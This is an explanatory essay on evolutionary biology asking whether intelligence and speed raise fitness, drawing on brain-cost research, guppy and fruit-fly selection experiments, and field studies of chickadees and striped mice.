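# Does intelligence confer a fitness advantage? Why evolution does not always favour speed or cognitive capacity

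## What fitness, intelligence, speed and dominance mean

Natural selection makes heritable traits that help organisms survive and reproduce more common from one generation to the next. Many people expect it to favour intelligence and speed, since a cleverer or quicker competitor should win. In Charles Darwin's example, as retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey, escape starvation and leave long-legged offspring. *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?* (Madden, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar expectation about cognition. People would call individuals that learn faster or remember more smarter, and would intuitively expect selection to favour them.

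The expectation now matters outside biology because some people argue that a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain, would come to dominate humanity. Whether the more intelligent competitor wins depends a good deal on how we define winning. Plants and bacteria, for example, have no brains but make up most of the living matter on Earth.

### Fitness

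Fitness is the expected contribution of a heritable variant to later generations, compared with rival variants in the same population. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals within a species differ, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. A monkey that works out how to open a new kind of nut may raise more young as a result, but natural selection will not make her ability more common unless her young inherit whatever made her good at it.

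Fitness refers to expected rather than actual offspring because, if the fittest were simply those that left the most offspring, "survival of the fittest" would be a tautology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, most philosophers of biology avoid this by treating fitness as a probabilistic tendency, comparable to fragility. A very fit animal can die without offspring through bad luck, just as a fragile glass can go unbroken. Luck also strongly affects whether new mutations survive. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) cites the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's result that, in a population of constant size, a new mutation with a small advantage *s* has a roughly 2*s* chance of escaping early extinction. A mutation that gives 1% more offspring is therefore lost about 98 times in 100, so one that improved learning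 could arise many times before it spread.

Once a variant has a foothold, the arithmetic is more favourable. In the standard model that Smith and colleagues describe, a variant's share of the next generation is

p′ = p × w / w̄

where p is its present share, w its fitness and w̄ the average fitness of the population. Take an invented example. Two variants start equally common, and one grows 1% faster per generation. Its fitness is 1.01 against 1, the average is 1.005, and after one generation its share has gone from 50% to about 50.25%, which no field biologist would notice. After 70 generations it is twice as common as its rival. After 500 it is about 145 times as common (1.01 multiplied by itself 500 times) and makes up more than 99% of the population. For a microbe that divides every hour, 500 generations take three weeks; for an animal with a generation time of 25 years, they take 12,500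 years.

That calculation does not include the size of the population. The faster-growing variant takes over in the same way whether the whole population is growing or dying out. For the same reason, as Smith and colleagues point out, relative fitness has no meaning across populations. Bacteria in a monkey's gut do not compete with monkeys for places in the next generation of monkeys. We can tell from the bacteria's enormous numbers that their way of life works, but not whether a cleverer monkey would have more offspring than the others in her troop. Likewise, the fact that humans outnumber chimpanzees does not show that cleverer humans had more children than other humans.

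Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, treat the fitness of a genotype as specific to one environment, including the other organisms in it. Intelligence therefore has no general fitness value. Its value depends on the population and the conditions it lives in, and can change when the food supply or the other organisms change.

An average count of offspring can mislead as well. The encyclopedia's entry on fitness borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which one organism has two offspring every year while another alternates between one and three. Both average two. But reproduction multiplies, so after two years the steady line has four members and the erratic line three, and after ten years the figures are 1,024 and 243. (The entry gives 512 for the steady line, which is one doubling short.)

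### Four measures of success

People who call an organism successful may mean that it leaves more offspring than its rivals, that its species or larger group lasts a long time before extinction (lineage persistence), that its kind is numerous or makes up a large quantity of living matter (abundance), or that it controls the resources and survival of others (dominance). People arguing about intelligence often switch between these meanings, but a trait that does well on one measure can do badly on another.

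Self-fertilising plants illustrate this. Several plants in *Capsella*, the genus of the common weed shepherd's purse, no longer need a partner's pollen. *Recent Loss of Self-Incompatibility by Degradation of the Male Component*, a study of a related plant, explains why selfing has a built-in advantage when judged by offspring. An outcrossing plant passes on its genes by two routes, through its own ovules and through pollen that reaches other plants. A selfing plant uses both routes and also supplies the pollen for its own seeds. A gene variant that promotes selfing therefore starts with a 3:2 advantage in transmission, and theory predicts that it will spread unless the inbred offspring are weak enough to cancel the gain.

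Selfing plants can also become abundant. They need neither mate nor pollinator, so they can colonise disturbed or newly opened ground, and *Competitive ability depends on mating system and ploidy level across Capsella species* describes selfing species as ecologically and demographically successful in the short term. The same paper found them to be poor competitors. Crowding out neighbours is about as close as plants come to dominance, and selfing species may be confined to places where they face little competition.

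*How rapidly do self‐compatible populations evolve selfing?* cites comparative studies showing that, in at least four plant families, lineages capable of selfing have higher extinction rates than close relatives that are not. In the potato family, the Solanaceae, outcrossing species often give rise to selfing ones, yet outcrossers still make up more than 40% of the species. *The Interaction between Selection, Demography and Selfing* attributes this to the higher extinction rate among selfers, possibly because selfing lineages accumulate harmful mutations.

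A similar distinction could apply to intelligence. People dominate other large animals, but that doesn't settle how long intelligent lineages tend to last.

### Intelligence and its two proxies

Researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence, as Gershenson (2021) acknowledges in *Intelligence as information processing*. He calls an agent intelligent if it transforms information in a way that brings it closer to its goals, which an outside observer decides. This definition is broad enough to include swarms, plants and bacterial colonies, which suits his aim of comparing brains with other systems. It works badly for a question about fitness because survival is one of the goals he lists. Anything that processes information in a way that helps it survive then counts as more intelligent, so the claim that intelligence aids survival is true by definition. It is more useful here to define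 intelligence narrowly, as the capacity to learn, solve problems and respond flexibly across situations, because an animal can have plenty of that capacity and still leave no young.

Biologists cannot observe this capacity directly, so they rely on two stand-ins. One is cognitive performance, meaning how well an individual does on a test of learning, memory, problem-solving or self-control. Performance is observable, but the same score can have several causes. In a detour task, for instance, an animal must go round a barrier to reach food instead of pushing straight at it. Researchers commonly interpret success as self-control, but Madden and colleagues note that the task may also measure how the animal learns a response. Hunger and earlier experience can affect the result as well. Some tests measure one narrow skill, such as short-term spatial memory, while others combine many scores into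 an index meant to resemble general intelligence in humans.

Testing is also slow, so most studies cover few animals. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* (Cauchoix and Chaine, 2016) describes a meta-analysis of three common tasks. In the species with the largest samples, individual success rates ranged almost continuously from 25% to 100%. Selection could act on variation this large if it is heritable. Some of it comes from age, sex, upbringing and experience, though, and a single test cannot separate those from genetic effects.

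The other stand-in is relative brain size, which is brain mass compared with the mass expected for an animal of that body size. Researchers can estimate it from skulls, which makes it practical for comparing hundreds of species, including extinct ones. But brains also process sensory information and control muscles, so a bigger brain doesn't necessarily mean better learning. Relative brain size can also increase without any gain in brain tissue if a lineage's bodies shrink faster than its brains.

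Some experimental evidence does link brain size to performance. Cauchoix and Chaine describe an experiment in which researchers bred guppies, small freshwater fish, for large or small brains. After two generations the lines differed by 9% in relative brain size, and the large-brained females did better on a numerical learning test. Cauchoix and Chaine caution that two generations are too few to separate inheritance from the effects of rearing. A result from one species of fish is also weak support for inferring intelligence from the skulls of mammals and birds.

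Fitness, like intelligence, is hard to measure directly. Most researchers cannot follow wild animals for a lifetime and count every descendant, so they count fledglings or copulations, or record which animals survive to the following year. Madden and colleagues observe that such measures get easier to collect as their connection to fitness weakens. A study may therefore find no link between intelligence and fitness because it measured one or both badly.

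### Two kinds of speed

Processing speed is how quickly an organism or machine takes in information and acts on it. It is separate from the pace of a life history, which is the timing of growth, reproduction and death. A life history is slow when an organism matures late and has few offspring. Bats combine fast processing with a slow life history. They steer by echoes in a fraction of a second, and most species bear a single pup at a time.

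Quick processing also differs from intelligence. A mouse that bolts from a hawk's shadow reacts fast and has no time to deliberate. Madden and colleagues suggest that responses to immediate threats may depend on instinct or on behaviour that makes few cognitive demands.

The pace of life affects evolution through generation time, the average age of parents when their offspring are born. Smith and colleagues explain that if individuals give birth at rate *b* and die at rate *d*, each leaves an average of *b*/*d* offspring over a lifetime, while the population grows at rate *b* − *d*. With 0.2 births and 0.1 deaths per individual per year, each individual leaves two offspring on average and the population grows at a rate of 0.1. As an invented comparison, suppose a rival variant doubles both rates. Its members still leave two offspring each, but they live half as long and the variant grows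 at a rate of 0.2. In 30 years the slow variant multiplies about 20 times and the fast one about 400 times.

No population keeps growing indefinitely. As crowding brings births and deaths into balance, growth falls to zero for both variants, and most of the advantage of living fast disappears. The advantage returns after a disaster kills many individuals, because the faster breeders refill the space first. The value of a fast life history therefore depends on how often such disasters happen.

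### When a trait helps individuals and harms their species

Relative fitness compares variants only with one another, so a variant can spread while making the whole population worse off. *Does senescence promote fitness in Caenorhabditis elegans by causing death?* describes a hypothetical population in which every animal ages and dies on schedule, leaving more food for the survivors. A mutant that stayed alive and kept breeding would leave more offspring than the rest and take over, even if everyone then starved. A group of restrained animals may outlast a group of greedy ones, but selection between individuals is far stronger than selection between groups. *Causes of maladaptation* notes that natural selection also sometimes favours individuals that consume more and degrade their surroundings in the process. These individuals get all of the extra food but bear only part of the damage.

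In the extreme case, which biologists call evolutionary suicide, a population adapts in a way that threatens its own survival. This happens in many mathematical models. Empirical researchers have paid it little attention, according to *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*.

In one group of ostracods, tiny crustaceans with hinged shells, fossil species whose males invested more in reproduction tended to go extinct sooner. Males in this group have longer shells than females, which house a large sperm pump and copulatory organs, so the difference between the sexes roughly indicates how much males invest in reproduction, even in species long extinct. Martins, Puckett and colleagues (2018), in *High male sexual investment as a driver of extinction in fossil ostracods*, compared 93 species from roughly the last 18 million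 years of the Cretaceous. Species with the highest male investment had an estimated extinction rate of 0.64 per million years, against 0.06 for those with the lowest. Those rates correspond to expected durations of 1.6 and 15.5 million years.

The pattern held after the researchers accounted for how widespread each species was and which family it belonged to, and a second set of rocks in Alabama gave similar results. It is still a correlation, and the evidence linking shell shape to male investment comes from living relatives. The relationship may also not be simple. Martins, Hunt and colleagues (2020) followed the group across a mass extinction in *Shifts In Sexual Dimorphism Across a Mass Extinction In Ostracods* and found that both very low and very high male investment became rarer.

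Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, lists large body size in mammals and asexual reproduction in animals among the other suspected conflicts of this kind. He does not regard conflict as the rule, because traits of individuals and traits of species can also work in the same direction. For example, a species with an unspecialised diet may also be widespread, which makes it harder to wipe out.

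Selection among species is limited by its pace. Species appear and disappear far more slowly than individuals do, and Jablonski argues that this is too slow for sorting among species to build something as complex as a wing. Sorting can still determine how many winged species there are. Similarly, a large brain has to evolve over generations through advantages to the individuals that have it, but extinction can determine how many large-brained species remain.

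## What a brain costs and when learning pays

A larger brain can spread through a population only if the animals that have it leave more offspring despite the extra energy it uses. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports that the human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the calories that a resting body burns. Gram for gram, it uses about twelve times as much energy as the rest of the body. In newborns, the brain's share of resting calories is 65%.

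In *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*, the biologist Anna Dornhaus distinguishes the constitutive costs of a skill from its induced costs. Constitutive costs come from growing the neurons and sense organs the skill requires and keeping them alive, so an animal bears them whether or not it uses the skill. For example, a bird that never needs to remember where it hid a seed still has to supply energy to the cells that would have stored the memory. Induced costs, such as the energy that firing neurons consume, arise only when the animal uses the skill.

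Learning also takes time and leads to mistakes, which Dornhaus counts among its most important drawbacks. An animal gathering information could be gathering food instead, and until it has learned the right response it will often choose the wrong one. Bumblebees need practice before they can handle an unfamiliar flower efficiently. Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, cites evidence that some fledgling birds die because they are still bad at finding food. Much of this harm comes early in life, before the animal has benefited from what it learns.

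### Why larger brains are harder to run

Communication between neurons accounts for 80% of the energy that the human cortex uses, and it gets harder as brains get larger. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons that lie further apart, so the axons, the fibres that carry signals between them, have to be longer. Signals then take longer to arrive unless the axons are also thicker. Scientific American reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes signals only about 40% faster. A signal takes more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. Extra brain tissue can therefore slow processing, even if it adds to intelligence.

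Making neurons smaller helps only up to a point. Neurons generate their signals with ion channels, tiny protein valves that sometimes open by accident. A thick axon has so many channels that one accidental opening makes no difference. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, calculated with colleagues that in axons about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single one can set off a false signal. He thinks the thinnest axons in the cortex are already close to this limit.

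Some lineages fit more neurons into the same amount of brain tissue. An owl monkey's brain has twice the mass of a marmoset's and about twice as many neurons. In rodents, doubling brain mass adds only 60% more neurons, because the neurons also get bigger. By this rule, a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a 45-kilogram brain, whereas a human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms. The same gain in cognitive performance could therefore be worthwhile for a monkey but require far too much extra brain tissue in a rat.

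### The expensive-tissue hypothesis

Per kilogram of body weight, humans use about as much energy at rest as chimpanzees do, although our brains are much larger. Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis in 1995 to explain this. The gut also uses a lot of energy, and humans have a small one for their size. If our ancestors ate richer food that needed less digestion, they could have managed with a smaller gut and used the energy saved to support a larger brain.

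The hypothesis predicts that animals with larger brains have smaller guts. Wilcox, in *Expensive Organs*, notes that comparisons among primate species do not support this. Such comparisons are limited because species differ in many ways at once, and an animal could get the energy for a larger brain by eating more or having fewer young. An experiment within one species avoids much of this problem.

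Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues carried one out on guppies, and it provided the evidence described earlier for a link between brain size and number learning. They could weigh a fish's brain only by killing it, so they let each pair breed first. They started with three separate groups of 75 pairs. In each generation of each group, they ranked the pairs by relative brain size and bred from the offspring of the top 20% for one line and the bottom 20% for another. The lines differed in relative brain size by 9% after two generations and by 15.4% by the fifth, when they also differed by 11.9% in their number of neurons.

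*Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy Reveals Costs* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) reported that the large-brained fish had smaller guts, as the hypothesis predicts, and produced fewer offspring. They did not make up for the smaller gut by digesting food more efficiently, and the females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks. Aiello was cautious about the result. She said in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that species seem to support large brains through a variety of trade-offs, and that she would like to see the experiment repeated in mammals such as mice. The guppy experiment shows that brains can get larger at the expense of the gut, but not that this happened in humans.

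It is less clear what the fish gained in return. A larger brain seems to have helped guppies with some tasks and made no clear difference to others. Healy and Rowe disputed that the number test showed better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their reading of it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. Some later evidence supports them. In *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014), large-brained males were faster to learn the route through a maze to a female. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test* reports a test of 96 females from the seventh generation, which had to keep relearning which choice brought food.

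Learning tests don't show whether the extra capacity helps a fish survive predators. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015) tested this in six artificial streams with gravel beds, running water and shallows where guppies could hide. Each stream held 800 guppies, with equal numbers of males and females and of large- and small-brained fish. Nearly all survived the first six weeks, and brain size made no difference to which ones died. The researchers then added a pike cichlid, which eats guppies in the wild, to each stream and counted the survivors every week for about three months.

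By the end, an estimated 50.2% of the large-brained females had survived, compared with 43.6% of the small-brained ones. Among males the figures were 38.3% and 40.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers suggest that large-brained females were better at avoiding the predator, while large-brained males lost any such benefit because they are also more colourful and easier to see. The researchers did not systematically watch the hunting, so the explanation for the males is plausible but untested in this experiment.

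The fish also had almost as much food as they could eat, which favoured the large-brained lines because a brain that uses a lot of energy does least harm when food is plentiful. The experiment measured survival but not number of offspring. The large-brained lines had fewer young, but their females survived better when a predator was present, and we do not know which effect would be larger in a wild stream.

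### The best amount of capacity

If more capacity brings both benefits and costs, there is some amount beyond which any more reduces fitness. A simple invented model shows where it lies. Let x be an animal's cognitive capacity, in arbitrary units. Suppose that capacity x brings a benefit of 10x/(1 + x). The first unit is worth 5, the second adds only 1.67, and no amount of capacity is worth more than 10. Suppose too that each unit costs c. The net benefit is then

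10x/(1 + x) − cx

An animal does best at the point where a little more capacity adds exactly as much benefit as cost. The extra benefit from a small increase in capacity is 10/(1 + x)² per unit. Setting this equal to c and solving for x gives

x = √(10/c) − 1

| Cost per unit (c) | Best capacity (x) | Benefit | Total cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
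| 0.4 | 4 | 8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |

When each unit of capacity costs 10 or more, an animal does best with none, even though capacity would still be useful to it. At a cost of 2.5 per unit, the best capacity is 1. An animal with a capacity of 4 would gain 8 but lose 10, so it would be the cleverest in the population but less fit than one with no capacity. At a cost of 0.4 per unit, the best capacity is 4, and its total cost is 1.6, compared with 2.5 for a capacity of 1 at the higher rate.

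The net benefit changes little near its peak. When c is 2.5, an animal with 20% more capacity than the optimum loses less than 2% of its net benefit. In a population that has evolved to its optimum, the cleverest individuals should therefore do slightly worse than average, but the difference would be hard to detect in field studies of individual animals. Intelligence could still be useful to the species even if such studies found no advantage for the cleverest individuals, because an animal with no capacity would lose the whole benefit.

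Real costs and benefits may not follow these curves. According to Laughlin and Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist who studies how neurons code information, each added brain cell probably brings less benefit than the one before. The assumption that every unit costs the same is more doubtful, because wiring gets harder as brains grow. If each extra unit costs more than the one before, the best capacity is lower than the formula gives.

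Selection can also set the level of each cognitive skill separately. Dornhaus describes the reed warbler, a small bird whose nests cuckoos lay their eggs in. It can pick out a cuckoo egg that looks almost identical to its own, but if it misses the egg, it raises a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like a warbler. This is probably because warblers reject so many cuckoo eggs that they seldom have to recognise a chick, so selection for recognising chicks is weak.

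### When learning beats a fixed response

Instead of learning, an animal can be born with a single response and always use it. This is cheap, and it works well if the response is usually right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an animal earns one unit if it chooses the better of two actions and nothing if it chooses the other. The same action is best in a share f of generations. An animal that always takes that action earns an average of f. A learner chooses rightly with probability r and pays c, which here stands for the whole cost of learning. It earns r − c on average, so learning pays when

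r − c > f

If the right action adds 1 to fitness and the wrong action adds nothing, a learner that is right 85% of the time but loses 0.1 by learning gains 0.75 on average. When the same action is best in 90% of generations, a fixed response gains 0.9 and does better than the learner. When the same action is best in only 60%, the fixed response gains 0.6 and the learner does better. But learning can be worse even in this more changeable world if experience is a poor guide. A learner that is right only 65% of the time gains 0.55, which is less than the fixed response gains.

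These average payoffs leave out the advantage of steady reproduction seen in Brandon's example. Animals that share a fixed response all go wrong in the same generation, while learners make their mistakes separately, so some are right in every generation and their reproduction as a group is steadier. If every animal leaves one offspring plus the payoff, learners do better in the long run as long as the same action is best in less than about 81% of generations. Going by averages alone, the limit would be 75%.

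In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) tested this reasoning on evolving populations of fruit flies. They varied how often the best choice stayed the same from one generation to the next, which corresponds to f, and how reliably a fly's own experience pointed to the best choice, which affects r. Some patterns of change favoured learning and others selected against it. Dornhaus cites the study to support the claim that an animal may do better choosing at random when its cues are unreliable enough.

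Reliability can also affect what an animal learns easily. In a later experiment, reported in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) produced lines of flies that were prepared to learn from different kinds of experience. According to a summary in *Origins of Knowledge*, they paired an unpleasant taste with either a colour or an odour for dozens of generations, and the associations that had been reliable for the flies' ancestors shaped what the flies could learn.

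Dornhaus contrasts two kinds of bee that seem to differ in whether learning benefits them. Some solitary bees in the southwestern United States collect food from a single species of cactus. They are born able to recognise and handle its flowers, so they waste little time and make few mistakes. Bumblebees visit many kinds of flower and can even learn to get food out of mazes built by scientists, but an inexperienced bumblebee may take quite a while to learn what a flower is. As long as its cactus keeps flowering, the specialist does better without the ability to learn. If the cactus disappeared, presumably only the bumblebee would cope.

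The two bees could live in the same desert. Learning helps only when the part of the world that matters to the animal, such as its food or its predators, is changeable, and this can differ between neighbours. Sticklebacks, a group of small fish, show that reliable cues matter too. Those that live near lake bottoms are very good at learning landmarks, while those that live in open water, where there are no dependable landmarks, never evolved the skill.

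### Flies bred for better learning

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki set up conditions in which better learning would help fruit flies reproduce, and then measured what the flies lost. They started from about 2,000 flies caught in Basel and kept eight experimental and eight control populations. In each generation, 150 flies per population could lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly. For the first three hours, one of the jellies offered to the experimental flies contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. The researchers then replaced both jellies with fresh ones without quinine. They bred the next generation only from eggs laid between the sixth and ninth hours on the fruit that had never been bitter.

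The bitter fruit alternated between generations. An inborn liking for orange would therefore help a fly in one generation and harm its offspring in the next, whereas remembering which fruit had tasted bitter would help in both. Because the researchers did not pick out the best learners, a fly could also succeed by laying more eggs on both jellies. Better learning would therefore spread only if its benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

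Better learning spread quickly. From about the fifteenth generation, the experimental flies consistently laid more of their eggs on the right fruit than the control flies did. They learned after a single 45-minute session with quinine, while the controls needed three to five sessions. They still avoided the bitter fruit three hours later, when the controls had forgotten. The improvement carried over to apple and tomato, which the flies had never encountered. Mery estimates that by generation 23 better learning gave the flies a 15% fitness advantage under these conditions.

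Fifteen generations take these flies about seven months, so the wild population already contained the genetic variation needed for much better learning. Natural selection had not produced that improvement in the wild. *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, a review of research on fruit flies, suggests that trade-offs may be part of the reason.

Mery and Kawecki found one such trade-off in the larvae. They put ten eggs from a test population in a vial with ten eggs from a standard laboratory strain, whose white eyes made the adults easy to tell apart. Each vial contained 125, 50 or 25 milligrams of yeast as food. With the most food, larvae from the good learners competed as well as larvae from the controls, but with 50 or 25 milligrams they did clearly worse. Crossing the populations with one another did not change this result, which rules out inbreeding as the cause. The larvae had no learning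 task in the vial, so the disadvantage was constitutive, meaning that it did not depend on using the ability to learn. It appeared only when food was short, so an experiment with well-fed animals would not have revealed it.

To test whether learning itself reduces egg-laying, the researchers trained adult flies every day for 24 days, alternating which fruit was made bitter with quinine, and compared them with untrained flies from the same populations. Training did not affect egg-laying in the control populations. In the good learners, egg-laying fell further over time in trained flies than in untrained ones. Of the five good-learner populations, two laid markedly fewer eggs, two got worse at learning instead, and one showed no clear change in either. In the last six days, the populations that still learned best had lost the most egg production. This fits the idea that when food is short,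 flies that use more of it for learning have less for eggs. However, the correlation covers only five populations, and Mery acknowledges that the good learners may simply have been more sensitive to quinine, although he thinks this unlikely.

Other species do not always show this disadvantage. *What are the costs of learning?* describes wasps of the species *Nasonia vitripennis*, which lay their eggs in other insects. Within ten generations, researchers bred lines that readily learned to link a cue with a reward. Their brains were no larger than those of control wasps. The study also examined lifespan, fat reserves and egg production, and found only modest trade-offs. Learning can evidently improve without a larger brain, perhaps through changes in how existing neurons work. The disadvantages seem to depend on which skill improves and how.

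In another experiment, Mery made the same fruit the right choice in every generation, so f was 1 and, under the simple condition, a fixed preference should have done better than learning. The flies that had a chance to learn evolved better learning anyway. The condition assumes that an animal with the right fixed response already exists, but these flies had to evolve one, and in the meantime a learner could do better than a fly with the wrong inborn preference. In the populations for which pineapple was always right, the chance to learn also led to a stronger inborn preference for pineapple. A stable environment may therefore favour learning for a while before it favours instinct.

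### Brains that shrink

If neural tissue uses a lot of energy, animals should reduce it when its benefits no longer justify that use. Some animals, such as the common shrew, do this within a single lifetime. The shrew does not hibernate and has to eat almost constantly. Its skull and brain shrink as winter approaches and partly regrow in spring. The usual explanation is that a smaller body and brain need less food when food is hardest to find.

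A sea squirt larva looks like a tadpole and has a simple brain, which it uses to swim and find a place to settle. Once it has attached itself to a rock, it breaks down most of its larval nervous system and spends the rest of its life filtering food from the water. It reabsorbs the tissue, which popular accounts describe as eating its own brain, but it also grows a new cluster of nerve cells suited to an adult that stays in one place.

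Shrews and sea squirts have each evolved a pattern of development that matches the amount of neural tissue to the needs of the season or the stage of life. Neither example is an evolutionary loss, because a shrew has the same genes in January as in July, and a sea squirt's offspring all start life with a larval brain.

In an evolutionary loss, the reduced form is inherited and replaces the old one across a population. Some populations of the Mexican tetra, a small fish, have lived in dark caves for many generations. They have lost their eyes, and the part of their brain that processes vision is smaller than in surface populations. Mery's flies may also have started to lose their improved learning ability. After an insecticide accident killed many of them, he suspended selection for five generations, and part of the improvement disappeared. Some populations had become very small by then, so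 chance may have removed some of the useful gene variants.

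## Do cleverer individuals survive and reproduce better?

Mery's flies evolved better learning because he gave them conditions in which it helped them reproduce. To find out whether better learning also helps wild animals, researchers give the same test to as many individuals of a species as they can, then record which ones survive or how many young they raise. If the animals with higher scores are more likely to survive or raise more young, selection may favour whatever the test measures.

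A link between scores and survival is not enough for evolution, though. A well-fed bird may solve puzzles and survive the winter because it is well fed, not because it is clever. Researchers try to account for this by including weight, age and sex in their statistical models. The differences in scores must also be heritable, and few people have checked this in the wild. Vámos, McCallum and Shaw (2025) describe the existing results as mixed in *The heritability of spatial memory and caching behaviour in a food-storing bird*.

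### What 45 studies found

Madden and colleagues screened 2,865 papers for their 2025 review and kept 45 studies of 26 species. They included only studies that tested animals before measuring their fitness, and they excluded artificially selected populations such as Kotrschal's guppies. These studies reported 211 relationships between a test score and some measure of survival or reproduction, 153 of them in birds.

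Of the 211 relationships, 149 (71%) were not statistically significant. Animals with better scores had higher fitness in 48 of the remaining relationships and lower fitness in 14. A result usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time, so if cognitive performance never affected fitness, we would expect about 11 significant results, with roughly as many negative as positive. The 48 positive results are far more than the five or six expected by chance.

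However, the published results are probably not a fair sample. Journals have tended to prefer significant findings, so other researchers may have found no link and never published their results. The reviewers also found that studies with larger samples were less likely to report a significant link. If the links were real and similar in size everywhere, larger studies should have detected them more often.

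Of the 62 significant relationships, 43 came with a restriction, such as holding for only one sex or depending on body mass. None of the 45 studies was pre-registered, meaning that the researchers had not publicly committed to a plan of analysis before they began, so some may have searched their data until they found a significant result in one group of animals. Researchers may also have legitimately chosen the group in advance because they expected cognition to matter most there, or cognition may really matter only in narrow circumstances. In that last case, selection on cognition would be patchy and might not push a species in any consistent direction.

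Studies linked cognition to survival more often than to reproduction. Using a statistical model, the reviewers estimated the chance of a significant result at 43% for survival and 9% for reproduction, with wide ranges around both figures (18% to 73% and 2% to 25%). This complicates the case for a fitness advantage, because reproduction is closer to fitness. But none of the studies measured an animal's total contribution to later generations. The closest measure was the number of young that reached independence in a single year, and many of the species breed for several years. Cognition can also affect survival in many ways, because survival depends on finding food, resisting disease and avoiding predators.

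Tests of broad skills, such as problem-solving, gave significant results more often than tests of a single narrow skill. The reviewers had expected the reverse, since researchers presumably pick a narrow skill because they think it matters to the animal. A broad test may draw on many narrow skills, making it more likely to include one that affects fitness.

### Why a missing link is hard to interpret

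The reviewers planned a meta-analysis, which would have combined the effect sizes, but decided it would not give robust conclusions. They instead counted significant and non-significant results, a method known as vote-counting. Vote-counting cannot show that the true effect is zero, because a small study will usually miss a modest effect.

Suppose the true correlation between test scores and number of young is 0.2 in every species, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A study of 40 animals would then find a significant positive link only about 23% of the time, so more than three-quarters of such studies would miss the link. That is close to the proportion in the review. Studies of 200 animals would find the link about 81% of the time, but in the review the share of positive results fell as samples grew. Small samples therefore can't fully explain the review's results, and some of the positive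 ones are probably flukes.

Much smaller effects could still matter to evolution. A researcher would need about 39,000 animals in each group to distinguish reliably between 50% survival among poor learners and 51% among good ones. No field study of cognition has used nearly that many. By the earlier calculation, a heritable advantage of this size could take over a population within a few hundred generations.

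Past selection can also hide the value of a trait. If every bird can find its hidden food because those that couldn't died out long ago, differences in memory will not explain why one bird outlives another, even though memory keeps them all alive. As in the earlier model, a population near its best level of capacity should also show little effect. Field studies can therefore show whether selection now favours better cognitive performance, but we can learn much less from them about why the species evolved the capacity it has.

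### Chickadees that remember where they hid their food

A link between intelligence and fitness should be easiest to find in an animal whose survival depends on a skill that researchers can test. The mountain chickadee, a small bird of western North America, is a good candidate. It stays in the mountains all year, hides tens of thousands of food items while food is abundant, and has to find them again in winter.

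In *Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees* (2024), Welklin, Sonnenberg and colleagues measured spatial learning and memory in 227 wild chickadees and tracked how long they lived. Birds with better spatial abilities lived longer. Western University (2024) describes the project as lasting more than a decade. In University of Nevada, Reno's *Chickadees with better spatial memory live longer*, Joseph Welklin explained that the study used a task relevant to the birds' way of life, whereas earlier work had relied on broad measures such as brain size.

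A better memory may help birds hide food better as well as recover more of it. Vámos and Shaw (2025), in *Individual variation in spatial reference memory influences cache site choice*, tested toutouwai, New Zealand robins that also store food. Birds that did better on one spatial memory task carried food further before hiding it. Widely scattered stores are probably harder for thieves to empty, so a bird that can remember distant hiding places may lose less food. The researchers did not show that these birds lived longer as a result.

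Memory may affect reproduction as well. *What's in a mate?* describes earlier findings that female mountain chickadees lay more eggs when breeding conditions are good and their mate has better spatial abilities. It is unclear how females can tell. They might watch males recover food or respond to something else that goes with good memory. Laying more eggs also doesn't necessarily mean that more offspring survive to adulthood.

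The chickadee evidence is among the best that cognition brings a benefit in the wild, but it concerns only spatial memory, in a species that relies on it unusually heavily. It gives little reason to think that better spatial memory would help a bird that finds fresh food every day.

### Striped mice and mouse lemurs

African striped mice face a more varied set of problems. In *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023) studied mice in a South African semi-desert, where the animals have to live through a dry summer with little food before they can breed. The researchers tested 143 adults and recorded how long each survived between 1 January and 15 July. They counted a mouse as dead if nobody had trapped or seen it for at least two months.

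One test measured how long a mouse looked at a moving spot of light. In another, the mouse pulled lids off wells to reach food. The researchers also put each mouse in a box near its nest, and it had to push open a door to get home. Later they locked one of two doors, let the mouse learn which one was open, and then switched which one was locked. Finally, the mice had to go round a transparent barrier to reach food.

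Mice lived longer if they mastered the escape box in fewer trials, or if they needed fewer attempts to get round the barrier. Males that coped better when the doors were switched also lived longer. But mice that opened more lids died sooner, even though the researchers had intended both the lids and the escape box to test problem-solving.

These results are fragile. The researchers' main table contains 24 statistical tests, of which we would expect about one to be significant by chance. Four were, all with p-values between 3% and 5%, just inside the usual limit. The barrier result came from only 31 mice. In the escape-box test, all but 13 of the 135 mice succeeded on all of their first three attempts, so the apparent benefit depends largely on what happened to those 13.

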